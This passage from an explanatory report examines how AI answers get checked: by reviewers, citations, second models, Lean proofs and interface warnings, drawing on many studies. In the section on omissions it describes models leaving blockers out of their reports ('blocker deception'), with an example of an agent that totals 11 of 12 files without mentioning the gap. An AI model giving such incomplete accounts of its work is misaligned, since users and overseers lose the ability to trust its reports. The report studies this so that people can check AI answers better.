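That is surely part of the explanation, but reviewers also assume that authors have read what they cite. This was a safe assumption when people could only find a reference by coming across the paper. Co-authors may be a better safeguard. Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of invented references falls sharply as teams get larger, as we would expect if co-authors catch each other's errors, though small teams may differ in other ways. Authors who cited nonexistent work also tended to have published much less than others in their field, so they were less likely to notice that a title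 was unfamiliar.

If a paper contains an invented reference, its authors, editor and reviewers all let a sentence through without seeing its source, though the paper's findings may still be true.

### A newspaper and a consulting firm

In court, the opposing side looks for errors in a filing before the judge decides. A newspaper article or a consultant's report has no opposing side, so the first outsider to check it is usually a reader, after publication.

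The New York Times corrected a remark it had attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives. According to the correction, quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, the remark was an AI-generated summary of Poilievre's views that the AI had presented as his own words. A reporter who uses quotation marks vouches that someone said those exact words, so somebody should have compared the quotation with a recording or a transcript. An editor reading the article would have had no reason to ask for this, because a summary of what a politician thinks sounds like something he would say.

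In June 2026, a report on AI from KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms, was found to be full of AI hallucinations, according to Hale (2026) in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI*. Whatever review it went through, nobody can have compared every claim with its source. People trust such a report largely because of the name on the cover. KPMG also earns much of its income from checking other companies' accounts, so it has people who know how to check claims.

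Both organisations have a reputation to protect, but that alone didn't get the check done. Legal liability would add to the pressure. Willison quotes an argument that a company should answer for an AI's summaries as it would for a human writer's, since otherwise it would gain by replacing careful writers with unreliable machines. The same reasoning made Air Canada responsible for its chatbot. But requiring someone to sign for the work, whatever the penalty, doesn't give them more time to read it.

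### When submissions double

If a conference receives 800 papers, sends each to three reviewers, and has 6,000 hours of reviewer time, each review gets two and a half hours. If submissions double and reviewer time stays the same, each review gets an hour and a quarter.

Halving the time a reviewer spends on a paper cuts the checking by more than half, because the reviewer has to work out what the paper claims before looking for mistakes in it. If that takes an hour, cutting the review from 150 minutes to 75 reduces the time left for finding mistakes from 90 minutes to 15.

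The last column of the table shows one solution, in which a single reviewer spends 15 minutes on each paper and rejects the weaker half.

| | 800 papers | 1,600 papers | 1,600 papers, half rejected after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the first look | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Full reviews | 2,400 | 4,800 | 2,400 |
| Time per full review | 2 h 30 min | 1 h 15 min | 2 h 20 min |
| Time left to look for mistakes | 1 h 30 min | 15 min | 1 h 20 min |

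A quick first look therefore recovers nearly all the lost time, but it helps only if a reviewer can tell in 15 minutes which papers are weaker. Rejecting half the papers at random would save just as much time, but it would also reject about half the good ones. Clumsy prose and ignorance of the field used to reveal many of the weaker papers, and a language model can hide both.

Something close to this example is now happening in theoretical computer science. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, had about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665. With 99 people on the programme committee, that is about 17 papers per member instead of eight, not counting the outside reviewers who help them.

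The committee saw it coming. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* points to a machine-learning conference, ICLR, whose submissions went from 12,000 to 20,000 and then to 60,000 in two years. It says that AI now lets people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. The committee therefore adopted several rules, which it calls experiments:

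- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Submissions carry their authors' names, and the organisers publish them.
- An author must record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work.
- Authors and reviewers may all use AI, but have to disclose it.

An author's signature is a stronger check when the paper is published under their name, because an author who submits a half-finished paper then risks having colleagues read it. An anonymous author risks only a rejection. STOC's *Call for Papers* also requires every author to be human and responsible for the submission.

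The cap on papers per author did less on its own than one might have hoped. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. We can't know how many would have come without those rules, but a cap on each author's papers doesn't limit the number of authors.

CVPR, a large conference on computer vision, has tried to link the number of papers submitted to the number of reviewers available. It allows up to 25 papers per author, but its *2027 Author Guidelines* allow each person only one paper on which no author has the publication record to serve as a reviewer. This directly addresses the problem in the example, though it is hard on a newcomer with two good ideas and no established colleague.

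### Correct papers and authors who understand them

Suppose Lena submits a proof that an AI wrote. It is correct, but she can't explain why the main step works. Milo understands every line of his own proof, but a small error makes it invalid. A reviewer who checks only the text will accept Lena's paper and reject Milo's, while one who only talks to Lena and Milo may do the reverse.

Which test to use depends on what the checker needs. An engineer who wants to apply the theorem needs it to be correct and may never meet the author. A judge needs the cited cases to exist. Conference organizers also want speakers who can answer questions, and a university hiring a mathematician wants someone who can judge new proofs as well as present a finished one. An author who understands the work can also help correct it. If someone asks about page 30, Milo may well find his slip, but Lena wouldn't know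 where to look.

STOC's video mainly tests understanding. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a visible speaker who is not an AI, and forbid using the video to correct an error or supply a missing proof. The video also brings back some of the lost effort, which *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity*, welcomes. Explaining a paper for 25 minutes is fairly easy for someone who understands it and unpleasant for someone who doesn't, so the video is evidence that the speaker understands it.

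It has weaknesses, though. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, because watching them all once would take 555 to 833 hours. They may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, and that threat could deter people even if few reviewers watch. The blog post raises the concern that this will hurt non-native English speakers. An author can also memorize a script, and reviewers can't interrupt a recording to ask a question.

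Live questions are harder to prepare for. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) supports a proposal from a group of theory faculty for hiring in the age of AI. Candidates would choose at most three of their works from July 2026 onwards for departments to consider, along with any number of earlier ones. Departments would then test more thoroughly than before whether candidates understand those works, for example with a "chalk talk" at the blackboard.

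The limit of three papers removes the reward for producing them in bulk and leaves the committee with an amount it can read. The interview takes far more time per person than a glance at a publication list, so departments can presumably interview only a shortlist. They still have to draw up that shortlist from documents, and Fortnow notes that many recommendation letters now seem to come from AI as well. Disclosures of AI use won't solve this problem either, because candidates will word them carefully once departments judge people by them.

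In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. A computer had checked that the proof was correct, but Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the day after the release that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs so far. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years, but she found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without an AI's help.

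## How far machines can do the checking

A computer confirmed OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture before almost anyone had understood it. If software could check every AI answer this way, readers' credulity would matter much less. But most answers aren't mathematical proofs, so developers rely mainly on weaker remedies. They give models sources to cite, have a second model check the first, and train models to make fewer mistakes.

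### Answers with sources

In *retrieval*, a program searches the web or a set of documents and passes what it finds to the model, which can then cite it. Axios reports that this has made answers more accurate, but not completely accurate. Yazan and colleagues cite 2025 findings by NewsGuard that chatbots still give wrong answers after searching the web.

A citation makes checking easier, but the reader still has to open the page, see whether it supports the sentence, and decide whether the page itself is right. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking tasks contain a claim worth checking, so few people will open every link.

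Software can do some of this work. Zhang and colleagues took 200 answers from a small OpenAI model, split them into claims, searched the web for each claim, and scored the answers by how much reputable material turned up. Right answers scored higher than wrong ones only 47% of the time, no better than chance. The test was hard because many web pages support popular misconceptions, and three-quarters of the questions came from a set built around them. The method was also crude, since the program looked for matching names and didn't check whether a page agreed with the claim. A model that read the pages would probably do better.

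Requiring a model to quote its evidence doesn't guarantee that the evidence supports its answer either. In *EviDial* (2026), a study of AI judgements about depression, three models all labelled the same 42 of 87 items correctly. The evidence was enough to support the label in only eight of those 42, and in six it pointed the other way. Making the models quote a decisive passage first didn't reduce the share of unsupported labels, because the material often contained too little evidence to quote.

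People who check sources can still be misled by them. Yazan and colleagues describe five experiments in which searching online about false or misleading news articles made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate them as true.

### Asking a second model

A second model can check thousands of answers overnight, but it helps only where it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. If one model accepts a share a of false statements and the other a share b, then the share that both accept is

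a × b + r × √(a(1 − a)) × √(b(1 − b))

where r is the correlation between their mistakes. When r is 0, knowing that one model got a statement wrong says nothing about whether the other did.

The table applies this to 1,000 false statements, assuming for illustration that the first model accepts 10% of them and the checker accepts 5%. The figures 0.26 and 0.36 are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured in open-weight models, using software that reads a model's verdict from its internal activity. A family is a group of related models, usually from one developer.

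| Relation between the two models' mistakes | r | False statements that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 5 |
| Typical of different families | 0.26 | 22 |
| Typical of the same family | 0.36 | 29 |
| The first model shares all the checker's mistakes | 0.69 | 50 |

Even in the third row, the checker flags 71 of the first model's 100 mistakes, so it is well worth having. But it misses 29, and we would expect it to miss only five if the two models' mistakes were independent.

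In this example, halving the checker's error rate while staying with the same model family reduces the shared mistakes from 29 to 19, whereas switching to a checker from another company reduces them to 22. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, changing family made no consistent difference. Shared mistakes fell from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims with one way of reading the models and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

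Models probably share mistakes because they learn from much of the same text, and because some wrong answers are especially plausible. For example, many websites wrongly name elephants as the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, and any model trained on them could repeat the mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

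Some of this agreement would happen by chance, because a question has only a few wrong options. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) allows for that. When an AI checker and an AI judge were both wrong about a claim, they gave the same wrong verdict about three times in five, compared with one in three by chance. Each comparison was small, with at most 32 claims.

Adding more models helps less than one might expect. If n models have an average error correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

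n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been expected to do so on fewer than one. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

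People's mistakes are correlated too, but usually less. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three leading companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

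A panel of AI judges can still be useful. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they did better than any one of them alone. Choosing a more varied panel also helped slightly in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), cutting wrong answers from 15.4 to 14.4 per 100 with the same number of questions answered.

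A vote among models cannot select a right answer that none of them gave. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems. Some of these may not be real failures, because a mistake in the answer key or a grading program that misread the format would produce the same result. Chen had already corrected one such grading fault.

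Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate models were, the more their errors resembled each other. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) asked models the same question 50 times and found that consistent answers were only weakly associated with correct ones. Consistency was least informative for the most consistent leading model.

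One simple test for errors needs no answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask a model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both answers are yes, one must be wrong. But if both answers are wrong, they don't contradict each other, so the test misses the errors. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give agreement between models, and which to trust when they disagree.

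### Proofs that a computer checks

Formal proof is much stronger evidence because the checker isn't another language model. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models write a theorem and its proof as code. A program called the kernel then tests whether every step follows from fixed logical rules, and it rejects a proof with a gap, however well the accompanying paper reads.

In November 2026, OpenAI published a Lean proof about the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies. Since 1965, the standard method has needed about N × log N operations for N samples. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the new theorem reduces this to about N × √(log N), up to a very slowly growing factor, and shows that no method can do better. The theorem counts only weighted sums of two numbers as operations.

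Within a day, a blogger called Ikesan had rebuilt the Lean proof on a home computer, which took about four hours. Ikesan found no unfinished steps or extra assumptions, and the checker rejected the theorem when Ikesan deliberately altered it. A person can run these tests without following OpenAI's 41-page paper or trusting its prose.

Proof checkers can't show whether the theorem in the code is the one people care about. *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the official Lean Language Reference, separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean accidentally allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so that version is false.

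Someone would soon notice that mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally limits the claim to even numbers that are both above 2 and below 2. There are no such numbers, so the claim is trivially true and Lean will accept a very short proof.

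This risk is small for the Fourier result because its statement is short and readable, and Maier finds that it matches the paper. A further result about multiplying polynomials has no Lean proof, however. Other statements are much harder to read. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. To know exactly what it proves, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. The Xena post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most complicated definitions.

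"Checked in Lean" can also cover less than the reader assumes. OpenAI's October release included 290 theorems with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and it warned that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues", as *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) notes. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted over a sign error.

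Proof checkers can also have flaws. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a flaw in its kernel. The Lean team says it posted a fix an hour after receiving a report of the flaw (quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* adds that nanoda, a separately written checker, didn't have this flaw. But nanoda had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Two independent checkers therefore protect well against accidents, but less well against someone looking for flaws. Such flaws seem to be rare, and this one took a deliberate trick to exploit, so it is no reason to doubt ordinary Lean proofs.

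Lean also can't check whether a theorem matters, and an engineer and a theorist who accept the same proof can reasonably disagree about how much it does. A signal with a million samples has a log N of roughly 20, and the square root of 20 is about 4.5, so the new method would at best need a quarter or a fifth as many operations. Maier expects MRI scanners and audio software to keep the old method, because the theorem doesn't count the time spent moving data, which makes up most of the running time in practice. The result is important to theorists because it proves a kind of lower bound they had sought since the 1970s.

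### Judgements that nobody can prove

Most research decisions have no automatic checker like Lean. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale of 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

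They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. It agreed 69% of the time on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

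These scores don't show that the models chose worse research, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked. The models were scored against expert opinion, and the experts agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions and filtering. Some had misread a proposal. A model that matched the experts perfectly would also share any blind spots they have.

The contrast with mathematics may come partly from training. Developers can use software to grade millions of attempted proofs, but they have no such grader for research proposals or for many everyday questions, such as whether a business plan is sensible or an essay is fair. A second model can assess these, but *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) shows the risk of treating agreement between models as proof. Three models classified why students were struggling in maths tutoring sessions, and they agreed with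 one another more than with the human experts.

### What an answer leaves out

Citations, second models and formal proofs mostly test what an answer contains, so they can easily miss what it leaves out. Suppose an AI agent has to add up a year's sales from 12 monthly files, but the file for March is missing. It adds up the other 11 and reports the total without mentioning the gap. The arithmetic is right and every figure has a source, so only someone who knows there should be 12 files will notice the problem.

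OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this kind of behaviour "blocker deception". In two of OpenAI's tests, the new models were more likely than the previous model to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, although they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI says extra instructions in its coding tool substantially reduce these omissions. Users can't easily tell how many remain, because a report that leaves out a problem looks like a report on work that had none.

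The same thing happens in medicine, where a Yale study described by Axios found that AI-written clinical notes often left out important details, such as how long a patient had had a symptom. A doctor who was in the room may notice the gap, but one who reads the note a month later probably won't. A checklist helps because it turns an omission into a visible blank, but someone has to know the work well enough to write it.

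### When errors become rare

Developers will presumably keep making models more accurate, which makes each answer safer to accept. But people may then use AI for more things and check its answers less. The figures in this table are invented to show how these changes can combine.

| | Earlier model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers used | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong answers | 50 (5%) | 100 (1%) |
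| Share of answers checked | 60% | 10% |
| Errors caught, if a check catches 80% | 24 | 8 |
| Errors that get through | 26 | 92 |
| Errors that get through, per 100 answers | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Checks made for each error caught | 25 | 125 |

Each answer is now just over a third as likely to cause an undetected error, but the total number of undetected errors has more than tripled. With the better model, the total exceeds the original 26 once people use more than about 2,800 answers.

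This result may be acceptable, since people also get ten times as many answers. Checking less may be reasonable too. A check should prevent more loss than it costs, so checking a typical answer from the earlier model is worthwhile if an error would cost more than 25 times as much as the check. For the better model, an error would have to cost more than 125 times as much. That could justify accepting a suggested headline without checking it, but hardly a drug dose. Going back to checking 60% of the answers would take 5,000 more checks and catch 40 more errors.

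It would take less effort to focus on the answers most likely to be wrong. If people could identify them well enough that the 10% they checked contained half the errors, the same 1,000 checks would catch 40 errors instead of eight. A model's own confidence could help people choose which answers to check, if they could see it.

The table also assumes that people stay just as good at spotting errors when errors become rarer, which is unlikely. As Bainbridge pointed out, people can't watch for rare events for long. People who check the better model's answers find nothing wrong 124 times out of 125, and may start to skim. If their success rate fell from 80% to 50%, checking 60% of the answers would let through 70 errors instead of 52.

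Employers can make human checking better or worse. A March 2026 paper cited by Axios found that service workers neglected to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. To measure how well people check, an employer could plant a few known mistakes among the answers, count how many the checkers catch, and tell them about the rest before anyone acts on those answers. This would also make errors less rare for the people checking.

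## Warnings, displays and training that help people judge answers

Software can't yet check most answers, so people still have to decide which ones to trust. Researchers have tried to help them with warnings, lessons, confidence labels and interfaces that slow users down. A good measure makes people reject more wrong answers without making them reject many more right ones. Several of the measures below mainly make people more suspicious of all answers, right or wrong.

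### Suspicion or better judgement

This table uses invented figures for 100 answers, 80 of them right. The warning makes people warier of every answer, while the better measure makes them warier only of the wrong ones. The last row gives d′, which is higher when people are better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| | No measure | Warning | Better measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (out of 80) | 72 | 56 | 72 |
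| Wrong answers accepted (out of 20) | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Suppose people look up every answer they reject, and each look-up costs $5. The warning leads to 22 more look-ups and catches six more errors, at about $18 per error. The better measure catches the same six errors for $5 each.

An experiment can make suspicion look like good judgement, because researchers often make the AI wrong about half the time. Suppose people see 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and a warning that makes them more suspicious raises the number they correctly accept or reject from 60 to 65. The same warning would lower that number from 78 to 68 if 80 of the answers were right and 20 wrong.

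Too much suspicion can lead people to reject correct answers. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 attempts by students to solve quiz problems with ChatGPT. In 46 of them, the student ignored a correct suggestion and then answered wrongly, compared with only 14 in which the student answered wrongly by following wrong or irrelevant advice. ChatGPT was presumably right more often than not, so students had more chances to reject good advice than to follow bad advice, as do most people who use a chatbot today.

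### Warnings and labels

ChatGPT carries the disclaimer "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested this disclaimer on a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. The disclaimer had no detectable effect on readers' trust in AI or on how far the article influenced their views. Other participants first read a 174-word explanation of why AI text can be biased or false. This lowered their trust in AI, but the article still influenced them about as much as it did readers who had no warning.

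In a second experiment with 620 people, the article included invented experts and statistics. A longer warning again lowered trust in AI, but its effect on the article's influence was small enough to be chance. After the article, some participants read a correction saying that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading and briefly giving the case against the theory. The correction weakened the article's influence. Among people who got both the warning and the correction, the article had no detectable influence.

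Spearing and colleagues suggest that the warned readers distrusted the article but knew too little economics to find its flaws. A correction supplies that knowledge, but somebody has to find the error first, and the correction wasn't detectably better than the warning when each was used alone. Nobody in the study read an accurate article on the subject, so we don't know whether the warning would have made people doubt that too. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, a paper on fake videos, notes that warnings sometimes make people sceptical in general.

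Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a warning with both right and wrong advice. They had 131 people sort images, for example into real photographs and fakes, with advice from a simulated AI. They told everyone that the AI could make errors, and also told one group to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. That group accepted 44% of the wrong advice and 85% of the right advice, compared with 46% and 86% in the other group. The instruction barely made people more suspicious. They received it only once, before a session of 216 images, and may have forgotten it.

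A disclaimer attached to each answer helped people judge advice in one of two tasks. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it. On the logic questions, this group followed more of the good advice and less of the bad than people who saw no reminder. The group didn't improve in this way on the jars, perhaps because people can reread an argument but can't count beans hidden in a photograph.

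The study's main measure divides the rate at which people follow good advice by the rate at which they follow bad advice. This ratio can rise when people merely become more suspicious. In the invented example above, the warning raises it from 1.3 to 1.75 even though people judge no better. The disclaimer passes the stricter test because people followed good advice more often and bad advice less often. But it didn't significantly raise the number of correct final answers, and Bo and colleagues point out that people may learn to ignore a warning they see every time.

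"AI-generated" labels have a different problem, because they identify who wrote a text but not whether it is true. Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested this label on news headlines in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*. The label made people slightly less inclined to believe and share the headlines, whether they were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. It lowered ratings by an average of 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points when false headlines were labelled as false.

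People seem to have assumed that an AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. When Altay and Gilardi explained that the AI had only polished the text or written a first draft, the label no longer had this effect. A company that wants readers to reject a false text should therefore label it as false, although someone must again first find out that it is false.

### Lessons about AI

A lesson can explain more than a one-sentence warning, including how a chatbot works and what to do about its mistakes. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short lesson on 36 Estonian high-school students. First, 19 of them read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, while the other 17 read only a general introduction. All the students then got eight maths puzzles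 with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong.

| | General introduction | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right answers accepted | 80.9% | 63.2% |

The drop in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the drop in the second is statistically significant. The gap between the two rows shrank from 25 percentage points to 14, so the lesson may have made students worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With so few students, the size of any effect is very uncertain. Students spent only about four minutes on the text, though Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments in which short texts reduced overreliance on other kinds of AI.

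A two-hour workshop had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 French pupils aged 13 to 15 who had attended the workshop with 40 who hadn't. The workshop taught pupils why chatbots make mistakes and had them practise judging whether a question gave the chatbot enough information and whether its answer was adequate. Two days later, both groups worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out important information.

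| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used a good suggestion | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Used a poor suggestion | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor one | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average mark out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop pupils avoided more of the poor suggestions and used nearly as many of the good ones, which is roughly the pattern a good measure should produce. Their advantage in telling the two apart could be due to chance, though. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. But the school assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random, so the groups may have differed beforehand. The bad answers were also mostly generic or incomplete, and a pupil who can notice that an answer doesn't address the problem may still be unable to spot an invented fact. The workshop didn't teach pupils to check facts against other sources.

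Lessons can also help people decide what to ask. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, ran a randomised trial with Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Some saw a short animation or a set of images about asking it health questions. Afterwards they were less inclined than the other participants to ask ChatGPT about higher-risk health problems, but just as willing to ask about lower-risk ones, so their caution was selective. The trial measured what people intended to do, not what they did.

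Familiarity with AI may also bring overconfidence. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. An employer therefore can't rely on staff's own view of whether a course has improved their judgement. In the French study too, pupils' descriptions of their own attitudes and habits didn't predict how they handled the chatbot.

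### Confidence labels

Unlike a general warning, a confidence label can help people see which answers to doubt, but an inaccurate label can mislead them. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers judged answers better when the confidence expressed in the wording matched the model's internal probability.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. People answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer with a label showing high, moderate or slight confidence, and could change their own answer. The AI was right on 10 of the 20. On eight puzzles the label matched the AI's accuracy, because the AI was either right and highly confident or wrong and only slightly confident. On seven it was either wrong and highly confident or right and only slightly confident, and on the remaining five it was moderately confident.

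Seeing the AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label fitted, but by only 2 points when it didn't. People who had been wrong mostly switched to the AI's right answer if the AI was highly confident, but mostly kept their own if it was only slightly confident. Everyone saw the same label on the same puzzle, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap between 20 and 2 points.

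The high and low confidence labels matched whether the AI was right on only eight of 15 puzzles, barely better than chance. People followed them anyway, without being told how accurate the labels were. A company that adds confidence labels without first checking them against the AI's record could therefore make its staff's decisions worse.

Highlighting doubtful words is another way to show confidence. Bo and colleagues marked in red or pink the words to which the model had given a low probability. On the logic questions, people who saw the highlighting rejected more of the bad advice, but they also tended to reject more of the good advice. The method has a weakness, because a word can have a low probability just because another would do as well. If a model splits its probability between "begin" and "start", the highlighting will make the sentence look doubtful even if the model's confidence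 in the fact is high.

Plain hedges may work better. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people rely less on wrong answers that open with something like "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depends on the phrasing.

### Answering first, waiting and explanations

Some interfaces make people think before they can accept an answer by delaying it, asking for their own answer first, or asking them to consider alternatives. Designers call these features *cognitive forcing functions*. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues linked overreliance to fast thinking, which suggests that slowing people down might help.

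People who write down their own answer before asking an AI have something to compare its answer with. Suppose Kira, the bookkeeper, writes "there's a limit, but I forget how much" before asking about the van. When she reads in the chatbot's answer that she can deduct the full price, she will notice the conflict and look up the rule. If she had never heard of the limit, writing down her own answer wouldn't have helped.

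Even people who answer first make many mistakes with AI advice. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people got 36.0% of the logic questions right alone and 46.1% after seeing advice that was right half the time. They would have scored 62.1% if they had picked the right answer whenever they or the AI had it. Everyone in this experiment and in the study of confidence labels answered first, so neither study can show how much answering first helps.

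A stronger version makes people work out the AI's answer. Bo and colleagues showed one group the AI's reasoning without its conclusion. This group rejected more of the bad advice in both tasks but took significantly longer. In the jar task, they were also more likely to ignore good advice altogether. Liu and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, also note that forcing people to think can make them reject correct advice.

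Extra time alone may mainly make people more cautious. In Puppart and Aru's study, students who spent longer on ChatGPT's wrong answers accepted fewer of them, but those who spent longer on its right answers rejected more of them. This is only a correlation, and students may have taken longer because they already had doubts.

*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for food scientists that delays an AI's answer until it has shown the evidence the AI found in a database. Six people with experience in food science tried it. Some recognised gaps in the database from their own knowledge, but nobody could check a fact missing from both the database and their memory. The trial was too small to show that this order works better than the usual one.

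An explanation helps most when it makes the answer easier to check. "The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05, which makes $1.10" is quick to verify, even for someone who couldn't have solved the puzzle. But "The team wears red because the director wanted a bold look" doesn't help a reader check whether the uniform is red. This difference may be why results on explanations conflict. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported in 2023 that explanations can reduce overreliance, while *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) concludes from other studies that explanations alone don't reduce it.

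Explanations can also backfire. Fregosi and colleagues describe studies in which an explanation made wrong advice look reliable, and one in which a confusing explanation put people off right advice. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes research in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions. Sources worked better, making people more likely to accept right suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones.

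### A display that counts the evidence

Opening sources takes time, so Zhang and colleagues designed a sidebar that summarizes the evidence. Their 81 participants each read three short texts, about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, and rated them from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some texts were accurate, and others contained made-up details such as a Chinese "Hua Dynasty". Each person saw one text with no signal, one with a banner labelling it as AI-made, and one with the sidebar. For accurate texts, the sidebar named sources and gave the number of verified claims, such as five out of five.

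| | Fabricated text | True text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| AI banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Evidence display | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

Without a signal, people's ratings of true and fabricated texts did not differ detectably (p = .43, meaning a difference this large would often arise by chance). With the display, they rated the true texts more than four points higher.

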